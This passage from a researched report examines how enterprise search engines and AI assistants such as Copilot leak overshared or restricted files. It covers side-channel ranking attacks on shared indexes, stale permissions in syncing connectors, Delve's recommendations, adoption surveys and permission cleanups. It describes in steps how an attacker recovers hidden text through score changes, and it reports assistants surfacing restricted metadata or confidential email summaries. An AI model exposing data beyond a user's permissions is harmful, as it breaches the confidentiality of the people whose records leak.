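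If the engine also ranks exact phrases, the method can recover text. Someone who knows three consecutive words in a hidden file can try every possible fourth word until the count rises above zero, then move on to the fifth. Büttcher and Clarke admitted that this might take a long time.

Their remedy was to filter before ranking. In their search engine, Wumpus, a security component sits between the index and the ranking code. When the ranking code requests every place where "salary" occurs, the component first removes the entries in files that the user may not search. The ranking code calculates all its totals from what remains, so hidden files cannot affect the scores or the order.

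They timed searches of 528,155 documents, using 100 queries. When the user could read everything, the first version took 54% longer than trimming the results afterwards, or 74% longer excluding time spent reading from disk. An improved version, which applied the restriction to combinations of words instead of each word separately, was only 12% to 17% slower. When the user could read 10% of the files, this version was 20% to 39% faster than trimming afterwards, because it had fewer documents to score.

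Memory was a harder limit, because the design kept 32 bytes in memory for every file and Büttcher and Clarke had no convincing way around this. The half million test files needed about 16 megabytes. IBM's intranet, which Hawking reports held around 50 million documents in 2003, would have needed 1.6 gigabytes, most of the memory in Büttcher and Clarke's computer.

Singh, Srivatsa and Liu turned the idea into a general rule. If I_S is everything a user can learn by searching and I_F is everything the same user can learn by opening files directly, a secure engine must ensure that

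I_S ⊆ I_F.

They wrote that the enterprise search products of Google, IBM and Microsoft all broke this rule. They proposed grouping files with identical permissions into separate indexes, so that each user searches only the indexes they are allowed to read. They worked through the attack in equations and were promoting a competing design, so their paper is weaker evidence than a test of the products would have been.

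*Side-Channel Attacks on Shared Search Indexes*, by Wang, Grubbs and colleagues, reported a working attack on live services more than ten years after Büttcher and Clarke's paper. The researchers first set up their own copy of Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine, with two users called Alice and Bob. They followed the recommended practice of adding a filter to each query so that Alice could search only her own documents. Alice's document contained a unique word. When Bob added documents with the same word, the score of Alice's document fell, and it recovered when the researchers deleted Bob's documents.

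So an engine can apply permissions inside the query, as early binding does, and still leak, because it calculates its word counts from everyone's files. To meet Singh's rule, the engine has to restrict the counts as well as the results. Wang and colleagues suggested instead taking the counts from public text unrelated to the users' files.

They also demonstrated the leak on GitHub, a service where programmers store code. GitHub divided its index into many parts, and the researchers needed 104 hours to place their own document in each of 191 parts. They estimated that they could then test a million words across all of them in about a day. That would be fast enough for an attacker who knew the first digits and the last four digits of a credit card number stored there to find the rest.

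For most companies this is a much smaller risk than oversharing, because the attack takes skill, patience and a reason to attempt it.

### Leaks around the results

Simpler leaks come from the other things a search page displays. If the page shows a count of ten results but lists only three, the user can tell that seven hidden documents match. Hawking lists hit counts as a possible source of leaks, along with the totals beside each search filter, summaries that cover several documents, and response times. With late binding, a slow search that returns nothing may mean that the engine found many matches and discarded them.

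Titles and snippets, the few lines of text under each result, can reveal more than a number. MITRE's *CWE-612*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers products that index private documents but do not properly limit who can use the index. MITRE considers the weakness especially dangerous if results include the text around the search terms, because an attacker can read a document piece by piece through targeted searches without opening it. The entry dates from 2007 and still describes the weakness as "probably under-studied and under-reported", so the small number of published cases is poor evidence that it is rare.

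Search engines can also leak information through the suggestions they make when completing words or correcting spelling. In the first section's payroll case, the employee had to type a question, but suggestions can reveal something the employee didn't ask about. White (2015), a search consultant, gave an example in *Can Your Search Application Keep a Secret?* of an employee who types "redundancy" and gets the reply "Did you mean redundancy Horsham?" The employee now has reason to suspect job cuts at the Horsham office, even if the engine hides every document about them. White wrote that many products don't filter suggestions by permission, either because nobody had thought about it or because checking would slow down every keystroke.

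Search logs can also leak secrets, because they record what people look for, and the staff who review them to improve the search engine may not have permission to know that. If a personnel director searches for an employee's name and "dismissal letter", the log contains a secret even if the search finds nothing. White raised this problem but did not report how often anyone had come across it.

Filters can also fail between organisations. In May 2020, Microsoft told some Office 365 customers that people searching their own company's files might have received another organisation's results. Those results may have included the file name, a brief description and "other relevant search data", according to Microsoft's notice, which a customer posted in full on the company's forum (Martin-Coupal (2020), in *MC213486 "Issue corrected"*). The Register's *Microsoft gives Office 365 admins the heads-up*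 (2020) nevertheless reported the company's assurance that "at no time were contents of search results accessible". Nobody could open the files, and the wrong results disappeared when the user refreshed the page.

Microsoft called the circumstances extremely rare and did not explain the cause. It gave administrators commands to list the titles and addresses that outsiders had seen. One person who replied to Martin-Coupal had a publicly funded health organisation as a customer, and said that a file name alone could sometimes require a formal breach notification. The leak was a failure of enforcement that Microsoft could fix in its own software, like the February 2026 fault in which Copilot ignored DLP rules.

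### Copied permissions return with assistants

Companies that install an AI assistant face the same choice between early and late binding, under different names. The assistant uses files in another company's system through software called a connector. The connector can copy the files and their permissions into the assistant's own index, which vendors call syncing or ingestion, or it can query the original system each time someone asks a question, which they call federation. According to *Gemini Enterprise*, a guide on Google's developer forum to setting up Google's assistant, copied data gives instant answers that are only as current as the last sync, while live queries are slower but always current.

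Microsoft warned about the copying method in its 2026 comparison of Copilot with rival assistants. It said the syncing connectors for ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini Enterprise apply SharePoint permissions "as of the last sync", which leaves a "stale permissions window" in which someone who has lost access to a file can still get answers from it. Microsoft gave no measurement of how long the window lasts. It also sells Copilot, and it recommends in the comparison that data stay inside its own systems. In Microsoft's tests, dated 18 May 2026, none of the assistants could open a file for a user who simply had no access to it.

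The rivals' documentation mostly supports the warning, but only for connectors that copy data. Google Cloud's *Introduction to connectors and data stores* says that a full sync can run at most every three hours, and may run only once a day or less. The quicker incremental sync omits deletions and "identity data", which records who belongs to which group. Google also offers a real-time sync, but its *Set up a Microsoft SharePoint data store* says that it does not cover identity data either.

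Vivísimo had advised the reverse in a KMWorld white paper, which recommended looking up group membership live whenever possible. The engine must respond immediately when an employee leaves or changes jobs, while permissions on individual documents change less often. If someone leaves the personnel group at 10 a.m. and Google's next identity sync is at midnight, the assistant may treat that person as a member for another 14 hours.

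Google and OpenAI also let customers choose live queries. OpenAI's *SharePoint app and setup in ChatGPT* says the app can search content that the user's Microsoft account can already access. Office 365 for IT Pros' *ChatGPT Enterprise Connects to SharePoint Online* (2025) explains that the app uses Microsoft's programming interface, as any other app would. It distinguishes this app from a newer syncing connector that an administrator sets up once for many users. Microsoft's criticism of old permissions applies to the syncing connector.

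Copying permissions causes the same delay in some of Microsoft's own software. Azure AI Search, which companies use to build their own assistants, can copy files and permissions from SharePoint. A preview version from May 2026 detects permission changes on files that have their own access control lists (ACLs), but not changes to a site or folder whose files inherit their permissions. Microsoft warns that the index "serves stale ACL data" unless an administrator starts a refresh, and it recommends live queries for anyone who needs SharePoint's full permission rules.

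Copies of permissions lag partly because of the number of requests a connector has to make. Merge, which sells connections between software products, gives a limit of 5,000 requests an hour for the permissions of single items in SharePoint. At that rate, checking a million files one at a time would take 200 hours, or more than eight days. Connectors can reduce this time by checking only files that have changed.

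Outdated permissions can do more harm in an assistant than they did in a search engine. When an employee clicked on a search result that relied on outdated permissions, the system usually checked access again before opening the file. An assistant with its own copy of the file can put the contents straight into its answer, so the employee doesn't need to open the original.

Live queries can leak too. In one of Microsoft's tests, an extra restriction limited a site to certain groups, none of which included the user. Claude Enterprise responded that it had found the file and gave a high-level summary based on "search metadata". This resembles the old problem with snippets. Microsoft says its systems check permissions at the moment of a live request, so if Claude was using live access, Microsoft's interface probably supplied the metadata.

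Assistants also divide documents into short passages, or chunks, and search those. With early binding, every chunk must carry a copy of its document's permissions, so changing one document's permissions may mean updating hundreds of chunks. The alternative is to fetch the most relevant chunks first and remove those the user isn't allowed to see before the model reads them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the easiest method to build and the weakest, because only one filter keeps forbidden chunks from the model. It recommends filtering by stored permissions first, checking again afterwards, and keeping the most sensitive material in a separate index, much as Singh, Srivatsa and Liu proposed.

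*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on these systems, cites a study in which fetching first and filtering afterwards exposed forbidden material in 86.1% of basic queries. The study may have counted searches that fetched forbidden chunks even if the filter then removed them before they reached the model, so the share of answers that leaked something may be lower. In another study the survey cites, filtering inside the database reduced leaks between customers from 0.2% to zero across 1,000 queries. According to the survey, leaks soon return when the stored permission data is imperfect.

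### A correct filter with the wrong permissions

None of these designs would have protected the payroll spreadsheet, because its access control list includes "everyone" and each design applies the list correctly. Büttcher and Clarke's safe design would treat the spreadsheet as a file the employee may search and rank it accordingly.

A connector can also expose content that the original system restricted correctly. Microsoft warns administrators who bring outside content into Copilot that setting its access to "Everyone" by mistake can cause oversharing.

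A good filter limits each person, or an intruder using that person's account, to the files the account is allowed to open. But an assistant can still combine several of those files into a conclusion that none of them contains.

The choice of filter also determines how soon a correction takes effect. With late binding, removing "everyone" from the payroll folder hides the spreadsheet at the next search. With early binding, the spreadsheet stays visible until the index updates its copy of the permissions. Vivísimo suggested a blacklist to remove exposed documents from the results at once in such emergencies, but called this an imperfect solution.

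The delay could last much longer if the folder were in SharePoint and the company had built its assistant on Microsoft's preview indexer. That indexer misses changes to permissions that a file inherits from its folder, as the spreadsheet does. After the company corrected the folder's permissions, the assistant could keep quoting the salaries until somebody refreshed the index.

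## What happened when software began to offer documents unasked?

A search engine shows an overshared file only to someone who types the right words. Delve, which Microsoft began rolling out in March 2015, showed employees a selection of their colleagues' documents before they had searched for anything. It was a page in Office 365, the subscription package since renamed Microsoft 365. Julia White, then general manager of the Office 365 team, presented it that year as a way to save the time people spent digging through email or asking around for files. It went to business customers worldwide, and some employees learned of it only when a new icon appeared among their apps.

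### How Delve chose documents

Delve relied on the Office Graph, a record of how an organisation's people and documents are connected. Paul Olenick, who worked for AvePoint, a seller of tools for managing Microsoft 365 content, explained at the time of the rollout that the graph stores actions as links. When an employee views a document, for example, the software saves a link between the two. The graph also records who works with whom. By March 2015 it had mapped more than six billion actions and interactions in six months, according to White.

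Suppose a payroll manager edits a draft pay review on Monday, and a colleague called Ben often works with this manager. When Ben opens Delve on Tuesday, the software does roughly the following:

1. It looks up the people Ben works with most, including the payroll manager.
2. It finds documents that are popular with those people, including the draft.
3. It removes every document that Ben has no permission to open.
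4. It shows the rest as cards, each with a title, a picture from the document, its location and the reason it appears.

Ben never sees the draft if it is in a restricted folder, but if the folder is open to everyone, the title appears on his screen even though he wasn't looking for it.

The third step is ordinary security trimming. Delve was a kind of search engine, because the graph sat in an index much like SharePoint's and Delve queried it through the same interface. But Delve wrote the query itself, using colleagues' activity instead of search terms.

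This probably changed which files came to light. Search could turn up forgotten files like the salary spreadsheet from the first section. Nobody had touched that spreadsheet for ten years, so Delve would have had no recent activity to go on. Delve was much more likely to suggest a file that someone was working on that week, such as the draft that the payroll manager edited on Monday.

Recommendations could also reveal information about people. Delve did not tell employees what their colleagues had read or whom they had emailed. But Petri, a website for IT professionals, gave the hypothetical example of an employee who starts emailing and sharing documents with a company counsellor. Traces of that contact might appear in Delve and reveal to colleagues that the employee was getting help. This would resemble the leaks through search suggestions. Petri suggested using a small pool of disposable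 accounts for such conversations.

### The complaints and Microsoft's reply

Petri reported that Delve "created quite a stir" because its "Popular Documents" view included files that people did not think they had shared. Rumours spread that Delve was showing employees documents they had no right to read. Petri dismissed the rumours as "rubbish" but noted that Microsoft was worried enough to add an in-app link headed "Are my documents safe in Delve?"

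Another Petri article attributed the problems to poor permissions. Many arose after organisations moved files from their own servers to SharePoint Online without paying much attention to who could open the new sites. Microsoft's newer groups and teams made this worse, because everyone in a team can open everything on its site and people easily forget who the members are.

Microsoft defended Delve with the same argument it would later use for Copilot. *Understanding security and privacy of Delve and intelligent experiences in Office 365*, a post on Microsoft's customer forum, stated that Delve never changes permissions and that users discover only what they already have permission to see. It was up to document owners to set the right permissions.

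One customer replied that Delve had "created a bit of shock". A contractor had phoned to say that she could see HR forms, invoices and other documents she was not supposed to see. The customer believed these files were in a private OneDrive folder and shared with nobody, and asked how to disable Delve across the company. Another forum member suggested checking OneDrive's "Shared with Everyone" folder. The customer promised to check, but the thread does not include the result. The contractor may have had a permission the customer had forgotten, or the software may have been at fault.

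No one in the thread showed that Delve had bypassed a permission, so Microsoft's statement may well have been correct, but it was a poor answer to the complaint. These customers had never needed to know exactly who could open their files, and they learned it from a page already visible to their staff.

Managers' reactions to Delve seem to have depended on whether someone explained it to them. One forum member recalled a SharePoint rollout in which Delve "freaked out a lot of people" and senior managers wanted it disabled almost at once. They accepted it after someone explained how it worked, and later training covered it openly. Brian Edwards, then a Microsoft employee, agreed that explanation helped but said that many companies did not invest enough in it. He said a company would switch off the graph indefinitely after just one senior manager stumbled across sensitive documents. Both accounts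 are recollections, and neither includes a count of the companies that kept the feature or turned it off.

### Opting out, hiding and switching off

Customers who disliked Delve had three main options. An employee could opt out, which stopped the software from using their activity to help others discover documents. An administrator could switch off the graph for the entire organisation or let staff hide individual documents.

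Hiding a document took a setting called HideFromDelve. Someone had to add it to the document library as a yes/no column, and an employee then ticked it for each file. Once the crawler had processed the change, Delve's query left the file out, although ordinary search could still find it. Olenick, writing for the European SharePoint Conference, thought this worked well for the occasional document but saw difficulties with using it across a company:

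- Every existing and future library would need the column.
- Staff would have to know which documents to hide.
- If a compliance tool ticked the box automatically, an employee could untick it.
- Other software that used the graph could still show the document.

Edwards proposed, but had not tested, reversing the setting so that Delve hid everything except libraries the company had approved. Other customers considered hiding whole sites from search, but Petri warned that this also hid them from the searches that organisations run for legal cases. Microsoft had removed employees' ability to hide their own OneDrive files from search in 2019.

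Switching off the graph was simple, but it also removed or weakened recommendations in other Microsoft products, and Microsoft advised against it. Customers told Olenick they wanted to start with a pilot group, or to keep Delve away from the HR department or senior executives, but the product had no built-in way to do any of this. One forum member's change management board refused to turn Delve on until it could test it, and Microsoft pointed that customer to an outside blog post with a script for the purpose.

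None of the three options changed a permission. After the company disabled Delve, the contractor who saw the HR forms could still have opened them through a link or an ordinary search. Olenick therefore urged customers to leave Delve on and correct their permissions. This was sound advice, and it also suited AvePoint's business. He had worked as an enterprise search consultant and said the same problem "would come up all the time" when customers indexed old file shares.

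Analysts with no permission tool to sell were more cautious. *Delve and Office Graph* (Trupin, 2017), written for the research firm Directions on Microsoft, said that the products posed security and privacy risks and that organisations might want to limit deployment until they understood the effects. This advice was hard to follow because organisations had no proper way to run a pilot.

Microsoft retired Delve on 16 December 2024, but the complaints do not seem to have been the cause. In its notice a year earlier, Microsoft (2023) said that other products already offered most of Delve's features, and that its most important feature was the page where employees updated their own profiles. Microsoft had launched Delve to help people discover documents, but it had apparently become a staff directory.

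Document recommendations continued after Microsoft retired Delve. Microsoft's *Guidance for retiring Delve in your organization* told administrators that nothing would change in the underlying services, and employees could find similar suggestions on the Office home page and in OneDrive. Microsoft also listed Copilot as an alternative for finding documents. Helm (2024), in *Delve Discovery, Profile App Retired*, likewise described Delve as mostly replaced. An organisation that had waited for Delve to go away still had the same permissions, and a more capable tool now relied on them.

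### Copilot from 2023 to 2026

Microsoft announced Copilot in March 2023 and initially required customers to buy at least 300 licences, which at $30 per user per month came to $108,000 a year. Gartner, a research firm that advises IT departments, noted in *How to Pilot and Assess the Value of Copilot for Microsoft 365* (February 2024) that Microsoft had dropped this minimum. Gartner still considered widespread adoption "far from certain" because of the price and the lack of proof that Copilot paid for itself.

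Few customers were ready when Copilot launched in 2023. In *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, Redmond (2026) called the lack of guardrails at the time "staggering". He wrote that old files had piled up for years, permissions were "an unmanaged jungle", and organisations relied on obscurity instead of planned protection. Tony Redmond has written about Microsoft's office software for many years and sells a handbook for its administrators, so he has some interest in readers feeling they need advice, but none in selling them a permission tool. His description closely matches what Olenick wrote about file shares in 2015. At least in Redmond's experience, eight years of warnings about search and Delve had evidently not led most organisations to clean up.

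Gartner's *Go Beyond Baseline Microsoft 365 GenAI Controls to Secure Copilot* (2024) gave an early warning about the same weakness. It called the exposure of poorly protected information inside an organisation "a serious and realistic threat", because Copilot let staff ask for it in everyday language. By April 2024, according to Gartner (2024), companies were increasingly asking their general counsel, the head of the legal department, to approve Copilot's deployment.

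Microsoft's safeguards came later than Copilot itself. In late 2024, Microsoft released a preview of a setting that keeps chosen sites out of Copilot and organisation-wide search. It previewed DLP rules for Copilot at about the same time, and in February 2025 it scheduled their general release for that June and July, more than two years after Copilot's launch.

On 17 December 2024, the day after Delve closed, alexpozin introduced Microsoft's blueprint for dealing with oversharing. Its three phases are a pilot, a full deployment and continued upkeep. In the pilot, a small group of employees uses Copilot on low-risk content only. Microsoft described this phase as optional and said many organisations might want to skip it.

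The pilot met one of the requests customers had made about Delve. Because Microsoft charges for Copilot by the user, a company can give it to 50 people and wait, whereas Delve arrived with software that everyone already had. But limiting the number of users does not by itself reduce the number of exposed files. If the salary spreadsheet is open to everyone, each of the 50 can find it through Copilot. Leaving HR out of the pilot would not help either, because other people's searches could still reach HR's files. A pilot protects those files only if the company also limits the content, as the blueprint recommends, or chooses participants it would trust with whatever they find.

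By mid-2026, Microsoft was reporting more than 30 million paid Copilot licences. Redmond put this at about 6.75% of the people who use Microsoft 365, which implies about 445 million users. He saw adoption speeding up and wrote that customers now had a range of tools for preparing their files. Many organisations may have found the licence too expensive or the benefits too small, so the low percentage does not measure fear of oversharing.

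### How many organisations held back?

Several surveys have tried to measure how much security concerns delayed AI assistants. Gartner's have the least obvious commercial slant, since the company sells research and advice. In its 2023 survey of Microsoft 365 customers, almost 60% of respondents put oversharing, data loss and content sprawl among the biggest risks. That figure combines three concerns, so the share concerned about oversharing alone could be lower.

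In August 2024, *Copilot for Microsoft 365* (Goss, Cain and Roth, 2024) reported that 60% of respondents to another Gartner survey were running pilots. Only 6% had finished one and were moving to a large-scale deployment. The paper named oversharing and security as significant influences on deployment. *The State of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Cain, Goss and Roth, 2024), a second summary of survey results, added that reducing the security risks took more effort than organisations had expected.

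Gartner's 2025 survey covered 187 leaders in IT and related roles. Moore (2025) reports in *Gartner: Microsoft Copilot hype offset by ROI and readiness realities* that Gartner analyst Dan Wilson presented the results in Sydney that May. Forty percent of respondents said their organisations were piloting Copilot, and another 19% said theirs planned to. Among organisations that had finished their pilots, 5% were moving to a larger deployment that year.

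Wilson said that most organisations were pausing to see where Copilot made sense. They seem to have doubted its value as much as they feared a leak, and Wilson spoke at length about how hard it was to show a return on investment. He also said that the work of reducing risk was "significantly greater" than most had planned for, partly because they had assumed their data was in good order. Some were giving Copilot only to low-risk, trusted users. Many were "just throwing training at the problem", but the training he described covered writing prompts and spotting outdated answers, which does not fix permissions.

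*Security and Governance* (Ryan and Roth, 2025), a Gartner summary from August 2025, reported that nearly half of respondents intended to run pilots or small deployments that year. Neither this summary nor Moore's article gives the share of organisations that delayed Copilot because of oversharing. The drop in piloting from 60% to 40% is also hard to interpret. Organisations stop piloting when they give up on Copilot, but also when they finish a pilot and go ahead, and the two surveys may have reached different kinds of organisation.

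CoreView, which sells a product for finding and correcting SharePoint permissions, announced in July 2026 that 66% of enterprises had delayed or cancelled Copilot over concerns that AI could expose confidential SharePoint data. It surveyed 279 decision-makers in IT, security and infrastructure, 86% of them in the United States and 28% in technology and software companies. CoreView's chief executive promotes the product at the end of the announcement.

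CoreView did not publish the question's wording with these results, and the wording matters. "Delayed or cancelled" groups a company that waited three weeks for a permissions check with one that abandoned Copilot for good. If the question mentioned confidential data, it may also have led people to cite that as the reason for a delay that had several causes.

Among top executives and vice-presidents, 73% reported delaying or cancelling Copilot, compared with 60% of managers. CoreView attributes the gap to senior people seeing the risks most clearly. But they also have the authority to postpone a project, and a manager may not know that the board put one off. Under either explanation, the 66% figure depends partly on how many executives were in the sample.

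Press coverage then altered another of CoreView's findings. CoreView's announcement said that 73% of all respondents were concerned that AI was already revealing sensitive information internally. Palmer (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*, instead reported that 73% of the organisations that delayed deployment did so because of this concern.

In a different CoreView survey, described in a press release that KOTA Radio republished, only 24% of IT leaders, and 32% in the United States, said they were facing resistance to AI from top executives because of security concerns. Resistance to AI in general differs from delays to one product, but the gap between 24% and 73% is a reason not to rely heavily on either number.

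Most organisations surveyed by ShareGate, which sells tools for managing Microsoft 365, have at least partially deployed Copilot. *Over 75% of Organizations Experience Microsoft 365 Governance Issues* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that ShareGate ran two surveys of nearly 1,800 IT professionals and leaders in nine countries. The share of organisations with a full Copilot deployment rose from 29% to 56% in a year. HCAMag's *AI governance gap exposes sensitive Microsoft 365 data* cites ShareGate results showing that 93% had a full or partial deployment.

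These results are consistent with CoreView's only if many of the organisations that delayed Copilot later deployed it. But CoreView also compared organisations "delaying" Copilot with those that had already deployed it, as if the two groups did not overlap. If they didn't, at most 34% of its sample could have deployed Copilot.

ShareGate's 56% is also hard to reconcile with Microsoft's sales. If more than half of all organisations had bought a licence for every employee, far more than 6.75% of users would probably have one. Respondents may have meant that the project was complete, or that everyone had the free version, Copilot Chat. ShareGate may also have surveyed organisations that were unusually keen on Copilot.

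| Survey | Sponsor's business | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varonis, 2014 | Permission tools and a search engine | More than 300 security professionals at two events | 68% named staff finding files they should not see as the biggest obstacle to enterprise search |
| Gartner, 2025 (Moore) | Research and advice | 187 leaders in IT and related roles | 40% piloting Copilot; 19% planning to |
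| CoreView, July 2026 | SharePoint permission tools | 279 decision-makers, 86% in the US | 66% had delayed or cancelled Copilot over data exposure |
| ShareGate, September 2026 (Muncaster) | Microsoft 365 management tools | Nearly 1,800 IT staff and leaders in nine countries, in two surveys | 56% had fully deployed Copilot |

The 68% from 2014 and the 66% from 2026 measure different things, so their similarity doesn't show that nothing has changed. Varonis asked security specialists for their opinions on obstacles, while CoreView asked a broader group about something their organisations had done. A person can consider exposure the main obstacle and still install the software. The products also differ, because enterprise search was usually a separate project, while Copilot is an addition to software the customer already uses.

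The surveys are better evidence that the worry persisted. Security staff raised it about search in 2014, and Gartner's respondents raised it about Microsoft 365 in 2023, before most of them could have used Copilot. Measures of confidence are less consistent. In 2014, most of the Varonis respondents doubted that their permissions were accurate. Lighthouse, which offers information governance services, cites a January 2025 Gartner report in which 47% of IT leaders had little or no confidence that they could manage Copilot's security and access risks. In ShareGate's survey, 93% were sure that their governance was ready for AI. People may have grown more confident, but it is at least as likely that they find it easier to admit that a task is difficult than that their own department is unprepared.

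### Reported exposures

The best-known story of an assistant exposing a file is fictional. On 1 December 2026 Kyler Cheatham, co-founder of a technology advisory firm, posted a TikTok sketch in which two people, both played by Cheatham, discuss what went wrong when an employee called Brenda asked Copilot for help with her goals for the next quarter. Copilot found a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggested that she plan around losing her job in February.

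John relied on Michael Bargury of the security vendor Zenity for real cases, but Bargury gave no number and named no customer. Microsoft first presented its own example to a conference audience as a hypothetical scenario, in which a question about the company's structure brings up a confidential reorganisation.

ShareGate's survey has the most reported exposures. According to Muncaster, 29% of respondents said AI had already brought up sensitive internal data it should not have been able to reach. HCAMag lists HR records among the data. The survey also found that 93% were sure their governance was ready. If the same people answered both questions, at least 22% of them reported an exposure and were still sure, because the two figures add up to 122%.

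Another of ShareGate's results makes the 29% harder to interpret. ShareGate found that 77% of organisations had had some kind of Microsoft 365 governance incident in the past year, and that in 26% of those, sensitive content had reached the wrong people. That is about 20% of all organisations, fewer than the 29% with an exposure through AI. Some of the AI exposures may have happened more than a year earlier, and the two figures may come from different surveys. Some respondents may also have counted near misses, in which an administrator testing Copilot saw a file it should not have found and corrected the permission before anyone else noticed.

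A survey by AvePoint produced an even higher figure. TechNadu's *AI Progress Hits Pause* reports that 75.1% of the organisations surveyed had at least one AI-related data security incident in 12 months, and that over three-quarters had delayed deployment, some by up to a year. The survey asked 775 business leaders about AI in general, so the incidents might include an employee pasting customer data into a public chatbot. Inaccurate answers were about as common an obstacle as data security (68.7% and 68.5%), so exposure was not the only reason for the delays.

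In the clearest documented incident, a fault in Microsoft's software let Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential from January 2026, although DLP rules should have blocked this. The emails were in users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders. In ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, a Microsoft spokesperson said that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. The fault showed that a safeguard could fail, but it was not oversharing, because people were reading summaries of their own mail.

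John, Muncaster and CoreView name no organisation in which an employee used an assistant to read an overshared file. Their evidence is weaker in this respect than the inspector general's reports on the VA, which identified the department, the drives and the kinds of records. The lack of named cases does not show that such exposures are rare, because they can easily go unreported. An employee who finds colleagues' salaries has opened a file with valid permission, so the access log looks normal. The employee may prefer to keep quiet, and the employer has little reason to publicise the exposure. In ShareGate's survey, 65% of respondents said that teams learn of incidents only afterwards, through audits or complaints from users.

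There is even less evidence about assistants other than Copilot. ShareGate's question covered Copilot and other AI tools together, and about 28% of the organisations using Copilot had three or more such tools, so some of the 29% may be due to a competitor's tool. John wrote that the problem was not limited to one company's product but gave no example from another. Microsoft's tests comparing Copilot with its rivals used files and restrictions that Microsoft had set up itself.

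ShareGate's vice-president of product, Benjamin Niaulin, told IT Brief New Zealand that "AI and Copilot didn't create the governance problem. They exposed it." Microsoft and its partners had been saying nearly the same thing about Delve since 2015.

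## Which ways of cleaning up permissions worked, and do they work for assistants?

Before AI assistants, the usual way to find overshared files was to search for them before employees could. Gillies, who worked on a law firm's search rollout, and the search consultant Arnold each wrote instructions for this. Most of their procedure is still usable, but its central step, a list of test queries, was designed for keyword search.

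### The search-era procedure

The advice in Gillies's 2011 post and in Arnold's 2008 post on ArnoldIT combines into five steps:

1. Take an inventory of what the organisation stores, and decide what the search engine should cover.
2. Index one repository, or a small part of one, before the rest.
3. Run test queries from a list of risky terms.
4. Correct the permissions on whatever turns up, or remove it from the index.
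5. After launch, read the queries that employees type, and look for risky terms missing from the list.

Gillies's firm started with only its document management system, so it could train people on familiar content before adding more. Arnold recommended starting with a narrow test crawl and expanding it on a schedule, leaving time at each stage to run queries and deal with the results. He also advised telling employees about the crawl in advance, so they could clear out their own folders, and warning managers that the search engine might have to go offline if something embarrassing appeared.

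The most specific part of the procedure is the list of risky terms, which Gillies called "dirty words". It has about two dozen entries, mostly to do with pay, promotion and partnership. He suggested asking finance and HR what they would search for, and also the pilot group, because its members would think of terms that the project team had not. He also proposed "cottage" and "country house", presumably because they lead to lawyers' private papers.

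Gillies warned that this testing might take more time than any other part of the project. He advised setting aside several months, depending on the number and size of the repositories. He also wanted firms to keep running new searches after launch and to set reminders to do so.

Some material was useful enough to index but too sensitive to display. Lawyers' time records, for example, reveal who has experience with a subject. Gillies suggested that a firm could index these records and use them to rank results without displaying their text. This works less well with an assistant, because once the model has received a time record, parts of it may appear in the answer.

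Neither Gillies nor Arnold counted exposed files before and after a cleanup. Their advice is sensible and comes from experience, but it does not show how much of the problem a firm could expect to remove.

### What a list of risky terms misses

Gillies's list could easily miss the salary spreadsheet from the first section. If its columns are headed "Name", "Grade", "Base" and "Uplift", the spreadsheet contains none of his terms. A secret project is just as hard to find unless the person compiling the list knows its code name. Microsoft likewise warns that its own automated detection might not recognise a product's code name.

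The list also turns up harmless documents. Gillies advised against automatically excluding everything that contains a curse word, because swearing is common in court transcripts and in emails that outsiders send to the firm. Searches for "last will and testament" find lawyers' private documents, but in a firm with an estates practice they also find ordinary client files.

Suppose a firm has 200 sensitive documents that everyone can open, and its list of terms matches 3,000 documents, of which 150 are sensitive. Somebody has to read 2,850 harmless documents to find those 150, which takes about 48 hours at a minute each. The other 50 remain open, and nobody knows about them. Adding more terms would find some of the 50 but also add to the reading.

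A new account that belongs to no department is a more useful test account than an administrator's, because anything it finds is probably open to every employee. An administrator who can open everything will also find confidential files whose permissions are correct.

### Why permissions drift back

A cleanup corrects permissions as of one day, but people keep changing jobs afterwards. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* describes the usual sequence. Someone moves to a new post and needs the old access "for a while", then the next request reaches the helpdesk and everyone forgets the first. It concludes that cleanups must be repeated, because oversharing resumes as soon as people create new sites, folders and links.

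White wrote in 2015 that organisations seldom manage permissions file by file when a member leaves a project or the project ends. Instead, they make everything open or keep everything closed. If everything is closed, a later search will not reveal that the project existed, and another team may repeat the work.

The administrators who set permissions often don't hear about these changes. Bauer, Cranor and colleagues interviewed 13 administrators at five organisations for *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management* (2009). Six described staff changes that nobody had reported to them. Only three of the 11 interviews concerned file systems, and the other eight were about doors and keys. None of the organisations was a for-profit company, so the study is better evidence of how permissions go wrong than of how often they do.

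One of the three file-system administrators, whom the researchers call Fred, looked up a folder's owner in its access control list and treated that person as the only one who could approve changes. Fairly often the owner had left the university, and Fred had to email an administrative assistant to ask who had taken over. The payroll folder has the same problem because the manager who shared it has gone, and nobody else may know why "everyone" is on the list.

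Another administrator tried to prevent errors by sending every department a monthly list of who had access to its rooms. Two people who received these lists told the researchers that they reviewed them only once or twice a year. When they did, they occasionally found someone who should not have had access.

Owners don't often revisit their own permissions either. In *How users use access control*, Smetters and Good (2009) mined more than ten years of records from corporate document-sharing systems. They found that users rarely needed to change access policies, but the policies they set were quite complex. If the same is true elsewhere, a bad permission can last for years because its owner has no reason to look at it, and may be hard to understand when somebody finally does.

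### Do access reviews remove excess permissions?

Many regulated organisations hold periodic access reviews, in which managers approve or revoke each entry on a list of who can use what. The available figures suggest that reviewers approve almost everything, so the reviews probably do little to reverse the drift.

Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, asked ten experts what share of authorisations in medium-sized and large organisations was excessive, and the average answer was 22.8%. They compared this with an earlier case study of an organisation in which reviewers revoked only 1.2% of the authorisations they examined. If both figures applied to a company with 10,000 authorisations, about 2,280 would be excessive and the review would remove 120. At least 2,160 of the excessive authorisations, or roughly 95%, would remain.

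The two figures come from different sources, and the first is an estimate by ten people, so the 95% is only a rough guide. Two of the four researchers work for Nexis, which sells access management software. But even if the experts were wrong by a factor of five, the reviewers would still have missed most of the excess.

Reviewers have good reasons to approve access. They are usually department heads with other work to do, and the long lists of roles and permissions they review may have names that mean little to them. They will soon hear about it if they wrongly revoke someone's access, but nobody may ever notice a wrong approval.

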